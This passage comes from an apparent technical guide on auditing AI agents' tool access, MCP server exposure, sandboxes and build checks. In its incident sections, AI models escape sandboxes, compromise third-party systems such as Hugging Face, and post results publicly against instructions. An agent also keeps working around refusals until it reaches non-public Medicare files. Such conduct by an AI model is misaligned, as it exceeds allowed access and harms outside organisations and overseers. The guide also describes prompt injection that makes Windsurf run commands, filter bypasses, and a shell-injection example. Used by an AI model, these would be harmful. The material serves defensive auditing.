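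Authorization could reasonably stay optional in the specification, since a public weather server doesn't need to identify its callers. Padilla's proposal would still allow such a server, but its developer would have to write one line to turn the login off, and a reviewer could search for that line. At present, servers are open because a line is missing, which is much harder to search for.

### How many servers are open

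Four studies have tried to measure the problem, but they counted different things:

| Study | Servers | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knostic, July 2025 | 1,862 found, 119 checked | Asked for the list of tools | All 119 supplied it without a credential |
| Censys, April 2026 | 12,520 services | Collected lists of tools and sorted them by name | 687 offered system control |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 | Connected and recorded the type of authentication | 40.55% had none |
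| Padilla, July 2026 | 640 confirmed, 414 audited | Sent test requests with a tool called Corvus | 91.8% of those audited had no OAuth |

The results of Zhou and colleagues and Padilla look very far apart, mainly because a server without OAuth may still require another credential. Zhou and colleagues counted 2,428 servers with OAuth, 2,312 with a fixed token or API key, and 3,233 with nothing. In one of Padilla's four runs, 106 of 464 servers let a caller use tools without any credential. Both studies therefore provide figures for both questions:

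| | No OAuth | No credential required |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 69.55% | 40.55% |
| Padilla | 91.8% of 414 | 22.8% of 464 |

Padilla's rate is higher for missing OAuth but lower for servers that require nothing. In the discussion section, Padilla calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated servers", which doesn't fit the paper's count. Some of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess, so the share of servers a stranger could use is probably somewhat above 22.8%, but nothing suggests it is close to 91.8%.

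Padilla's choice of servers also raises the 91.8%. Corvus didn't audit servers that answered the first connection with an authentication error, so it left out many of the servers most likely to be properly protected. Knostic's result may have a similar explanation. Its program confirmed a server only if the opening request succeeded, which would exclude any server that asked for a credential straight away and make a rate of 119 out of 119 much less surprising. Knostic's figures are also more than a year old and now mostly of historical interest.

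Zhou and colleagues' figure of 40.55% is probably the best available estimate for servers on the public internet, because they counted servers both with and without authentication. They also checked a random sample of 100 and found only one that wasn't an MCP server. But they could count only servers that two search engines for internet-connected machines had found.

Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. The customer database was the only exception they reported, but they don't say how many servers they looked at, so readers can't work out how common such cases are.

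Censys found that 42.6% of services had exactly the same tools as at least one other service. Some are probably copies of published examples, while others are multiple installations by the same organisation. Censys also found a server named `prod-corp-mcp-server`, on 18 machines, that advertised a production database's configuration and what appeared to be numerous API keys. It concluded that the server was most likely a honeypot (a decoy that security researchers set up to attract attackers) or an invented test.

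Servers that let a caller run commands are the most worrying group. Censys put 687 services in its "system control" category, which includes command execution, process management and control of a computer's screen and keyboard. It sorted services by their tools' names and never called the tools, so some may not work and others may be decoys. About 90 services had tools with names such as `run_command` or `execute_command`.

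Padilla also reports the number 687, but as the count of individual tools, across 640 servers, that can run shell commands without authentication. The two figures could match by coincidence, but Padilla's looks too high given the paper's other results. Padilla describes the servers rated critical as those with unauthenticated shell access, and counted 17, 41 and 35 of them in the last three runs. Even if no server appeared twice, those 93 servers would need to average more than seven such tools each to reach 687. Padilla gives no count of critical servers for the first run, which covered only 72 servers.

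Padilla cites Censys for a different figure, so someone may have carried the 687 over by mistake. Until Padilla publishes the underlying list, it seems best not to rely on this number, and certainly not as confirmation of the Censys result.

A server that uses OAuth can still be open to strangers. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 such servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The most common flaws, found in 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself without a person's approval. They chose servers that supported this feature, so the percentage doesn't apply to OAuth servers in general. The July 2026 specification discourages the feature but still allows it for compatibility with older systems.

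None of these scans could reach servers inside company networks. The shop's order server might be unreachable from the internet and still accept requests from every laptop in the office, including one that an attacker has taken over.

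## Code-running tools and sandboxes with unintended reach

An agent that can run code on an office laptop can call any unprotected server the laptop can reach, even if nobody connected that server to the agent. Suppose the shop's managers want sales charts, and the developer builds them an internal agent with one tool, `run_python`, which runs any Python the model writes. The advertised and executable sets each contain one function, but the agent's effective reach could be wider than that of an agent with forty ordinary tools.

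Like `run_sql`, `run_python` lets the model write the operation itself, but it isn't confined to one database. A few lines of Python can read a file, start another program or send a request to any address on the network. The model can therefore use any function the machine can reach, limited only by the permissions of the account that runs the code and the credentials the code can find. Leaving `refund_payment` out of the agent's tools wouldn't help much if the code could read a staff key and connect to the shop's web service, because the model could write the refund request itself.

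Developers use sandboxes because the limits on such an agent have to come mainly from the place where its code runs. To make the charts, the code needs only a copy of last month's orders, Python with a drawing library, and a folder for the finished pictures, so access to anything else is excess.

### What a sandbox can leave open

Many developers use a container as a sandbox and describe it in a settings file. This one, for the container manager Docker, has several common mistakes:

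```yaml
services:
  charts:
    image: shop-charts
    network_mode: host                             # the host's own network
    env_file: production.env                       # every secret in the file
    volumes:
      - /home/dana:/work                           # a whole home folder
      - /var/run/docker.sock:/var/run/docker.sock  # control of Docker itself
```

Each line probably solved a problem for somebody. For example, Dana's home folder may be where the order file happened to be. Together they leave open six things that the charts don't need:

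| What stays open | Setting that causes it | What the model's code can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared folder | A `volumes` entry for the whole home folder | Read and change everything in it, including login keys |
| Environment variables | `env_file` | Use every password and token in the file |
| Docker's control socket | A `volumes` entry for `docker.sock` | Take over the host |
| Local services | `network_mode: host` | Call services that listen only on 127.0.0.1 |
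| Cloud metadata address | Any network setting that lets requests reach 169.254.169.254 | Get credentials for the machine's cloud role |
| Outbound internet | Host networking, or Docker's default network | Send data out, download programs and act on other people's systems |

Docker's control socket is the most dangerous of these. Programs send commands to Docker through this file, and developers sometimes share it so that an agent can start test containers. Docker normally runs with administrator rights on the host, so code that can use the socket can have Docker start another container that can access the host's whole disk. Marking the socket read-only doesn't prevent this, because the code can still send commands through it.

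Environment variables can also reach code that runs outside a container. If an application runs the model's code with Python's `subprocess` module, that code inherits all the application's variables, including any passwords stored in them, unless the developer passes a shorter list.

A container normally has its own 127.0.0.1, separate from the host's. Host networking removes the separation, so the model's code can call any debug interface or tool server that runs on the host without a login. Going back to Docker's default network restores the separation but still allows outbound internet access. The code may still reach the metadata address, depending on how the cloud machine is set up.

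An application can request these internal addresses even without a code-running tool. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how this can happen when an MCP client logs in to a remote server. The client fetches several web addresses that the server supplies, and a malicious server can supply the metadata address or the address of a local service. *Security Best Practices* suggests sending these requests through an outbound proxy, which forwards permitted requests and blocks those to internal destinations. It warns developers against writing the address check by hand, because attackers can write an internal address in forms that a simple check misses. The client also has to check each redirect, because a harmless-looking address can redirect to an internal one.

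The charts agent needs no network at all, so its settings can be much shorter:

```yaml
    network_mode: none
    volumes:
      - ./orders.csv:/data/orders.csv:ro    # one file, read-only
      - ./charts:/charts                    # finished pictures
```

With these settings, the code can't reach local services, the metadata address or the internet, and it has no production secrets to find. Other agents need some network access, for example to install packages. A proxy with a list of permitted addresses is a reasonable compromise for them, though an agent may still be able to send data to any permitted site that accepts uploads. The developer also has to check any helper that moves files into or out of the sandbox, since the Semantic Kernel download function defeated an otherwise sound sandbox.

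### When a setting is itself a command

A host starts a local MCP server by running a command from its settings. In MCP's Python kit, the developer writes something like this:

```python
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["myapp.py"])
```

The host runs the command and then exchanges messages with the new program, but nothing ensures that the program is an MCP server. If it isn't, the host gets an error only after the command has run, according to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. Anyone who can set the `command` field can therefore run any program on the host with the host application's permissions. AutoJack, the attack on AutoGen Studio, worked by supplying such a command.

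OX Security, which sells software for securing code, argues that this is a design flaw rather than an ordinary coding error, because MCP's official kits behave this way in every supported language and developers inherit the danger without knowing it. The code contains no warning for a developer who passes a value from a web form into the field. OX had to make more than 30 separate disclosures, but argues that one change to the kits would protect every project built on them.

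Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour expected. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* quotes Anthropic's reply that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default"; the post's author promotes a rival way of running agents. OX says Anthropic also considers checking the input to be the developer's job. FastMCP's maintainers similarly told OX that the local connection is meant to start programs.

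The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project gives a fuller version of this reasoning in its *Security Policy*, which states that the local connection "is not a sandbox". A local server is a program the user has chosen to run, so a malicious one can already run arbitrary code, and checking the messages between host and server would not change that. Anyone who wants the server to have fewer permissions than the host has to isolate it separately.

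This argument works well when the developer writes the command, because the developer could have run the same program anyway. It is much weaker when a product lets someone else write it, as in several of OX's cases. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, let anyone who could reach its web interface add a local server without logging in. Its developers designed it for local use, but OX found 915 copies on the public internet. Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote connections in its interface, but its server also accepted local ones, which OX's researchers used to run commands on Letta's production machines.

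In the code editor Windsurf, the agent could write to the file that lists MCP servers. A prompt injection could make the agent add an entry to that file, and Windsurf then ran the command in the entry without asking the user. An agent that can write to such a file can in effect run commands, even if its only listed tools edit files. An auditor therefore has to check which files the agent can change as well as which functions it can call.

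OX proposed four remedies, including a default block list of high-risk programs and a setting that developers would have to turn on before running arbitrary commands. Its own tests give a reason to doubt the block list. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already permitted only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got past these filters in one step, because a permitted program could start others. flyingpenguin concludes that filtering in applications can't work and that the kits must change. But a block list in the kits would have much the same weakness, since developers commonly start local servers with Python, which can run anything.

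The opt-in setting seems more useful because a reviewer could search for it, but it wouldn't completely solve the problem. The kit can't distinguish a developer's command from one that came from a web form, so it would have to require the setting for many harmless commands too, and developers might start adding it out of habit.

OX's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations is hard to interpret. An installation is at risk in this way only if an untrusted person, or an agent reading untrusted text, can influence the command. The flaws in particular products are better evidence. OX lists ten, of which it marked three as patched and six as only reported, with a warning for the last. (Two of the ten have the same CVE number, presumably by mistake.)

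In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency found that some MCP implementations let attackers' input run without suitable limits. The guidance calls for more careful coding and clearer specifications. The MCP project has made some progress on this. It now requires any application with one-click installation of local servers to show the user the exact command in full and get approval before running it. It also recommends, but doesn't require, running the command in a sandbox with minimal permissions.

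### What happened at AI developers in 2026

AI developers give models code-running tools in an enormous number of training and test sessions, so they rely heavily on sandboxes. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models had reached systems outside their sandboxes. Some cases began with a wrong setting, and in others the model got past a barrier.

Anthropic's cases were of the first kind. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had compromised the live systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that someone had accidentally given the models internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. A news article republished by the Office of Congressman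 Ted Lieu (2026) describes a similar case, in which one of Meta's models hacked a third party's system after a misconfiguration by an outside testing company gave it internet access.

In OpenAI's best-known case, in July, its models got out of their sandbox during a test and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) attributes this to a vulnerability in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict risky cyber activity because the test was meant to measure that activity, but it had not intended the models to reach Hugging Face.

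OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes. Many of the workloads involving Astra, a forthcoming model with strong hacking skills, were still on hold when the post was published on 18 August.

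OpenAI's new rules require isolation for the place where the model's code runs and also for software that an attack could compromise while it processes the model's output, since even a program that only reads the output can have flaws. The network controls are meant to prevent a single compromised program from providing, on its own, a path to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds even when it isn't using them.

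OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, tested them by attacking them and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI said it needed time to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security, so the pause alone isn't evidence of a configuration error.

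Smaller incidents inside OpenAI are closer to everyday software work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one test, the model circumvented its sandbox's restrictions and posted its results to a public GitHub project, although it had been told to post them only to Slack. OpenAI paused access to the model, built a monitor that follows a whole session, and tested the monitor by replaying some earlier situations.

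The monitor missed some actions, all of which OpenAI judged to be of low severity. In one case, searches had got stuck and every command was hanging when the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its pod, the isolated unit in which it was running. The command timed out and never took effect. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model got around a restriction, since the command could affect only processes it had permission to stop. If a pod contains only the agent's current task, such a command would stop only the agent's own work, but in a shared pod it could also stop somebody else's.

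In another case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and, with no good reason, began connecting to other pods that belonged to the same employee. It also tried to connect to other employees' pods and failed, but apparently nothing restricted its access to the rest of its owner's work. This looks like accidental exposure, because the task didn't need that access and probably no one decided to grant it.

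OpenAI's July and August posts don't attribute any of this access to a configuration error. The July post says the public upload happened because a persistent model found a weakness, and it presents the other two incidents as unwanted behaviour by the model. But the August changes, particularly the cut in standing privileges, suggest that the company also thought its systems had allowed too much. Narrower permissions for the agent's identity would have blocked the connections to its owner's other pods, however the model behaved.

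### The Australian health portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking for public figures on how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It gained non-public access to a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed internal files, but no individual patient records. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*.

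On one reading, the agent got past the portal's defences. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent kept working around blocks after the portal refused its requests. TechRadar similarly reported that the agent found a vulnerability after the normal route failed. OpenAI also called the problem a security vulnerability in its email to the government.

The other reading emerged in late September, when an archived copy of the portal's code seemed to show that the portal itself sent visitors to a guest endpoint that needed no password. Aviv Nahum of Above Security told SC Media that, if this evidence holds up, the agent went through "a door that was left open". In that case, the main fault was a misconfigured server like those described in the previous section.

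The two readings are partly compatible, since an agent could be refused several times on one route and then follow the portal's own code to another. A guest endpoint may also be proper on a site that publishes statistics. How an agent got from there to internal files still needs explaining. If an ordinary request returned them, the portal was open, but if the agent had to write a special request to make the server do something its developers hadn't intended, it exploited a flaw, even though no password was involved.

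The agent's activity logs would settle most of this, since they should record its task, the addresses it requested in order, what it sent, and what came back. Arti Raman of the security company Portal26 pointed out in September that neither OpenAI nor the government had released them. The server's logs could confirm the requests, and its design documents might show what guests were meant to see.

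Other incidents make both readings plausible. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had found an exposed access key for a health reporting system in Victoria and used it to retrieve configuration details and survey statistics. That was largely a failure to protect the key. But another OpenAI model sent specially written queries to a fire history service in New South Wales and worked out database details that were not meant to be public.

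OpenAI's later testimony fits a weak or missing control better than an elaborate attack. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". Kwon also agreed that the government might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. The testimony doesn't rule out the first reading, because an attack can be simple. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on officials' emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra, but slow handling after the breach can't show how the agent got in.

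Under either reading, the agent's internet access was not a configuration error at OpenAI, because the agent needed it to look for public statistics online. But the task required only permission to read public pages. Kwon told the inquiry that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. That is sensible, but an operator can also restrict which sites an agent may contact and what kinds of request it may send.

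## Listing what the model can call and comparing it with what was approved

An operator can restrict an agent sensibly only after finding out what it can already do. This takes an inventory, a list of every function each agent can call and the permissions behind it. The auditor compares the inventory with the approved tool list, then removes or approves each difference. No single record is complete enough to serve as the inventory:

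| Where to look | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | What somebody believed when writing it | Everything that has changed since |
| A captured request to the model | The tools offered in one session, to one kind of user | Other users' tools, and tools loaded later |
| A server's `tools/list` | The tools the server offers to one credential | Tools that it doesn't list but would still run |
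| The dispatcher's code | The functions it would run if the model named them | What the credentials behind those functions allow |

Documentation is the least reliable of these. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models, describes an MCP server called `zerops-mcp` that was documented as read-only but had an undocumented operation for updating users in its code.

### Find every agent and tool server

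OWASP's separate list of MCP risks, still in beta, includes "shadow MCP servers". These are unapproved servers that developers, researchers or data scientists start for an experiment or for convenience, often with default credentials. An auditor who asks each team to report its servers will miss the ones people have forgotten.

The auditor can start by searching the company's code repositories for MCP developer kits, agent frameworks and settings files that list servers. Bills and API keys from model providers show which applications call a model. No-code products such as Copilot Studio need a separate check.

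The auditor can also scan the company's network for MCP servers. The July 2026 version of MCP requires every server to answer a `server/discover` request, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes. Older servers use an opening handshake instead, so the scan should try both.

The same version requires web requests to carry the method and the tool's name in two headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, so a gateway that handles the company's traffic can log each tool call without reading the body of the request. But a log based on these headers can miss servers that use older versions of the protocol. In Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, nearly all the exposed servers still used the first version, from 2024. Local servers that exchange messages directly with their host don't appear in the gateway's log, so the auditor has to look for them in the settings on developers'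 machines.

Most companies will probably find something. Wiz, which sells cloud security software, found MCP in 80% of the cloud environments in its data, and about one in six of those environments exposed at least one server to the internet.

### Write the approved tool list from the task

It is best to write the approved tool list before looking at what the agent has. Someone who starts from the existing tools can easily copy a mistake into the list, and the comparison will then never find it. For the support assistant, the list might begin like this:

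```yaml
agent: support-assistant
task: answer questions about a customer's own orders, open returns
approved_by: head of customer service
tools:
  look_up_order:
    parameters: [number]
    permissions: [read orders]
  create_return:
    parameters: [number, reason]
    permissions: [read orders, create returns]
```

After reading the code and definitions of the two tools, someone can add details that tie each entry to a single tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the tool's identity, its version, a hash of its schema and the registry it came from. A hash is a short string computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different string.

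If the task seems to need a tool but nobody can justify the tool in a sentence, it is better to leave it out and see whether anything stops working. Adding it later takes a few minutes.

### Capture the request sent to the model

The auditor should capture the request at the last point before it leaves the application, for example in the function that sends it to the model provider. Checking the settings isn't enough, because code may add tools after applying them. Rapid7 describes such a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In versions before 2026.4.20, bundled tools could be added after the filter that enforced the agent's restrictions had run, so the agent could have tools that its settings prohibited.

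A captured request shows the tools for only one session. If the shop's application gives staff more tools than customers, a request from the customer chat won't include the staff tools. The auditor needs at least one request for each user role, and another for each setting that changes the tools, such as a debug flag. The auditor needs to save only the tool definitions and can leave out the rest of the request, which may contain customers' messages. Asking the model to list its tools is easier, but the answer may be incomplete or wrong.

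### Deferred tools

An agent with hundreds of tools may not load them all at the start. Developers can mark some as deferred, so the model gets their full definitions only after searching for them. Whether a captured request includes these tools depends on the product.

According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, an application using Anthropic's models sends every tool definition in every request, including the deferred ones. Anthropic then withholds the deferred definitions from the model until a search finds them. The request therefore gives an auditor the full list that an audit needs, including definitions the model has not yet seen.

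OpenAI's *Tool search* describes two kinds of search, one run by OpenAI and the other by the application. In the first, the application declares the deferred functions in its first request. In the second, it can return tools that the first request didn't mention. The application can also add tools partway through a conversation with an `additional_tools` item. The auditor then has to extract tools from every request in the session and from the code that performs the search.

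A developer may not know that an agent has deferred tools. OpenAI's Agents API automatically defers tools from MCP servers if the model and provider support deferral.

Servers can also leave tools out of the list they return. In the source code of ToolRegistry-Server's *MCP Module*, the function that answers `tools/list` omits deferred tools, which the model is meant to find with `discover_tools`. But the function that handles calls checks only that a tool exists and hasn't been disabled, so a caller who knows a deferred tool's name can run it without searching first. The auditor should therefore list every tool in the server's internal table, including deferred ones.

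### Query each server and read the dispatcher

For every server on the list, the auditor sends `tools/list` with the same credential that the application uses. The tools returned may depend on the caller's permissions, so an administrator's credential could add tools that the agent can't call, and an anonymous request could leave some out. If the application uses several credentials, the auditor sends a separate request with each.

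A large server may also split its list into pages. A single call in MCP's Ruby kit returns one page, not the full collection, as Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* explains. The auditor's program has to keep asking until the server stops supplying a marker for the next page:

```python
tools, cursor = [], None
while True:
    page = client.list_tools(cursor=cursor)
    tools += page.tools
    cursor = page.next_cursor
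    if cursor is None:
        break
```

Even a full list of tools doesn't show which ones a caller can run. About 70% of the exposed servers in Wiz's data returned their whole list to an anonymous caller, but only about 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool. A server can also run a tool that it doesn't list, as the Kubernetes server did with its delete tool.

The auditor therefore also has to read the dispatcher and note every collection it searches for a tool's name. Some dispatchers search a second collection by design. Microsoft's *FunctionInvokingChatClient.AdditionalTools Property* describes a dispatcher for .NET applications that searches the tools in the request first, then a collection called `AdditionalTools`, which the application doesn't include in the request. Microsoft provides this collection for model services that already have tools configured. Every function in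 such a collection belongs in the inventory, even if a developer had a good reason to put it there.

### Record each tool's identity and permissions

A tool's name isn't enough to identify it, because two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. According to the Model Context Protocol, even the name a server gives itself may not be unique. The inventory should therefore record each tool's name along with the package or address its server came from.

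The server's version matters because a tool's behavior can change while its schema stays the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared releases of real servers. An older release of the reference MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, treated one argument as a Git option and created a file. A newer release with the same schema rejected the call. Similarly, version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, let a call change the database in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 refused it. A hash of the schema would be identical before and after these fixes.

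The auditor should look up the credential behind each tool and record what it allows, rather than take permissions from the hints that MCP tools can carry, such as whether a tool only reads or can destroy data. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools on public servers and found that 26% had no hints. The hint about destructive changes is meaningful only for tools that can write, and just 12.9% of the tools examined had a usable one. Under the protocol, clients also should not trust hints from servers they don't already trust.

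### Compare the lists

The short pseudocode below makes the comparison. `approved` and `found` map each tool's name to a record of its definition and permissions. `found` combines everything the auditor collected, and `advertised` contains the tool names from the captured requests.

```python
def definition_hash(tool):
    fields = ["title", "description", "inputSchema",
              "outputSchema", "annotations"]
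    definition = {f: tool.get(f) for f in fields}
    return sha256(to_json(definition, sort_keys=True))

def compare(approved, found, advertised):
    differences = []
    for name, tool in found.items():
        if name not in approved:
            where = "advertised" if name in advertised else "executable only"
            differences.append((name, "not approved", where))
            continue
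        if tool.hash != approved[name].hash:
            differences.append((name, "definition changed"))
        extra = tool.permissions - approved[name].permissions
        if extra:
            differences.append((name, "permissions added", extra))
    for name in approved.keys() - found.keys():
        differences.append((name, "approved but missing"))
    return differences
```

Sorting the keys keeps a harmless change in their order from changing the hash. For tools from someone else's server, the comparison should also report version changes, for the reason Kim and Kang found.

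Suppose the shop's auditor runs this on the support assistant. The approved list has two tools. The captured request has a third, `run_report`, which a developer registered for the managers' weekly sales figures. The dispatcher searches every function in the application, so it would also run `refund_order` and `export_customers`.

| Tool | Approved | Advertised | Executable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
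| `look_up_order` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No difference |
| `create_return` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Definition changed |
| `run_report` | No | Yes | Yes | Not approved, advertised |
| `refund_order` | No | No | Yes | Not approved, executable only |
| `export_customers` | No | No | Yes | Not approved, executable only |

Of the assistant's three unintended tools, only `run_report` is advertised, but the assistant can still run the other two. An auditor who read only the captured request would have found `run_report` and missed the two that could do the most damage.

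The change to `create_return` is easy to miss. Since the approval, a colleague has added a parameter so that the function can save a printable return label:

```text
approved:  create_return(number, reason)
now:       create_return(number, reason, label_path)
```

The model can now choose where on the machine the function writes a file, much as it could with Semantic Kernel's download helper. Comparing names won't reveal this change, because the function's name is the same. The change also wouldn't affect a fingerprint of tool names like the one Censys used to spot identical servers. It does change the hash of the full definition. The list should store the definition next to its hash so that the auditor can see what changed.

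Some existing checks hash too little of a tool's definition. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) tested one version of mcp-scan, a security scanner for MCP, and found that it hashed only the description. It gave no warning when a tool gained new parameters but kept the same description.

Each difference then needs a decision. The developer can stop registering `run_report` for customer chats. To block `refund_order` and `export_customers` there, the dispatcher should accept only the tools granted to the current request. Deleting the two functions would be the wrong repair, since staff may need them and the dispatcher would still run any function added later. The `create_return` function could save labels in a fixed folder under a name it generates, so that it no longer needs the new parameter. If the shop keeps any of these differences, someone with authority over the assistant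 should add it to the approved list with a reason. After the repairs, the auditor runs the comparison again.

### Turn the comparison into a build check

A build check is a test that runs automatically when a developer proposes a change to the code, and that blocks the change if it fails. The shop's check could be very short:

```python
def test_tools_match_approved_list():
    approved = load("approved_tools.json")
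    for role in ["customer", "staff"]:
        found, advertised = collect_inventory(role)
        assert compare(approved[role], found, advertised) == []
```

A developer who adds a tool, a parameter or a permission now gets a failed build. To fix it, the developer has to undo the addition or get the approved list changed.

According to pkg.go.dev's *toolsnaps* (2025), GitHub's MCP server has a test that compares each tool's schema with a stored copy and fails if they differ. If the copy is missing, the test creates one on a developer's own machine but reports an error in the shared build. A developer who changes a tool on purpose sets the `UPDATE_TOOLSNAPS` variable so that the test saves the new schema.

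This is convenient, but it lets the person who made a mistake approve it with one command. The shop should require somebody else to review any change to the approved list. Most code-hosting services can enforce this for a single file.

GitLab, another code-hosting company, has used two kinds of test for its own MCP server. In *Make MCP tools/list spec self-updating and lock tool schemas*, a developer replaced about 640 lines that spelled out every tool by hand. One new test fails if a developer defines a tool but doesn't make it available. That suits a company that wants to publish every tool it writes, but it would be wrong for the shop, because it would push developers to expose more tools. Another test fails if a tool is missing from a table of every tool's name and hints. GitLab soon used it to find a read-only tool with a stray hint. GitLab also made the tests of individual tools stricter,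 so that an extra parameter now fails the build.

Vercel's AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications, includes two functions for detecting changes to MCP tools. `fingerprintTools` hashes each tool's description, input schema and title. `detectToolDrift` compares two sets of hashes and, according to Socket's copy of the code, reports which tools were added, removed or changed. Neither function checks permissions, and the application has to store the approved hashes and handle any differences itself.

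Permissions are the hardest part to check in a build because they are often not in the code. The build may use a test database, with an account that has different rights from the one in production. The check has to query the production database or cloud provider for the permissions of the assistant's production account. Someone can also add permissions to a role through a website without changing any code, and no build runs when that happens, so the shop should run the same comparison against the live system every night.

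Ideally, the application would also read the approved list when it runs and build both the request and the dispatcher's collection from it. Then a tool that isn't on the list can't run, even if the check misses it.

### When to repeat the audit

The auditor has to repeat the comparison after updating a dependency, because a toolkit may have gained functions or a framework may have changed its dispatcher. The same applies after going back to an older version, which can bring back behaviour that a later release had fixed, as with the Git server. A new comparison is also needed when a web service that a converter turns into tools gains an endpoint. When someone changes a role, the auditor has to check every tool that uses that role and any other role it can act through.

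Servers run by other people change often and without much warning. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) studied the public MCP registry, a catalogue that applications use to find servers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network addresses. More worryingly, 370 servers had kept their name in the registry while moving to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but a user can't tell a routine move from a takeover by looking at the registry.

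Among servers that changed at all, half had already changed on the day they were first published. This suggests that a yearly review is far too infrequent, though it doesn't show that tools become dangerous within hours, since many of these early changes may be corrected typing errors. Checking the registry can't replace querying the server, because none of the registry's 72,606 version records contained tool definitions.

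A server can announce a change to its tools while it is running. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript kit, a tool's description changes from "Run the weekly report" to "Run the weekly report and email it", and the server sends a notice that its tool list has changed. The notice doesn't include the new definition, so the application has to fetch the list again and compare it with the approved one. Under the protocol's July 2026 version, only applications that have asked for these notices get them. Querying the list every night is a useful backup if the query goes to the server rather than to a stored copy.

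The application's own approval prompts won't replace this comparison. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP products, including developer kits, coding tools and a scanner. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for a new approval when an approved tool's schema widened. VS Code, for example, identifies a tool by its name, so the approval still applies after the schema changes.

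### What the check costs developers

Running the comparison takes very little time. The main cost is people's attention, because someone has to read each difference and decide. Ameur and colleagues estimated this cost from 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They counted how many times each rule would have asked for a new approval of a tool that was already in use:

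| What triggers a new approval | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 |
| A change that may let the model send values it couldn't send before | 645 |
| A change that makes old calls fail | 617 |

Every rule would also have flagged 907 new tools for review. The last rule is close to how developers usually judge an update, but it is a poor test of safety because it would have accepted 412 changes that let the model send something new. The researchers judged that at least 76 of those changes added or widened an argument that affects what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. Desktop Commander's command tool gained a `shell` argument that lets the model choose which program interprets its commands. A server for automating mobile phones added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools, the same kind of change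 as the one to `create_return`.

The third rule, which the paper proposes, avoids nearly half the approvals that a check of the input schema would require. But it ignores changes to descriptions and accepts changes that only narrow the schema, so a server could make either kind of edit and change the tool's behaviour at the same time without triggering a new approval. Of the 2,004 approvals required under the strictest rule, 807 came from changes to only a description or title.

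The number of approvals depends heavily on which servers a team uses. The strictest rule would have required about one approval for every three updates to the official reference servers, but about eight per update to popular servers from other companies. The study covered only official reference servers and 15 heavily downloaded ones from elsewhere, with at most 20 releases of each, so other teams' numbers could be quite different.

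The shop should use the strictest rule for the support assistant, because it takes little work with only two tools, both in the shop's own code. A team with dozens of outside tools may do better using the input-schema rule to block builds and a daily summary to report changed descriptions. Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 approvals over 21 months could lead people to approve changes without reading them. Removing unused tools is a safer way to reduce the number of approvals than loosening the rule.

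## Finding exposure in source code and settings

Even an approved tool can do far more than anyone intended. Semantic Kernel's hotel search, for example, could run any command available to the account it ran under, because of how the code handled one argument. Static analysis, which examines a program's code and settings without running it, can find many such faults. Developers can use it before release, and it can't accidentally delete a customer's order because it doesn't touch live systems. It also covers code that seldom runs, such as a tool that appears only when a debug setting is on.

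### One flawed tool, step by step

Suppose the shop's warehouse staff have their own assistant, and a developer gives it a tool for printing return labels:

```python
@tool
def print_label(number: int, printer: str):
    """Print the return label for an order."""
    path = f"labels/{int(number)}.pdf"
    command = f"lp -d {printer} {path}"     # lp is the print command
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
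```

The model writes the printer's name, and the function puts that name into a shell command. If the name contains a semicolon followed by another command, the shell runs that command too.

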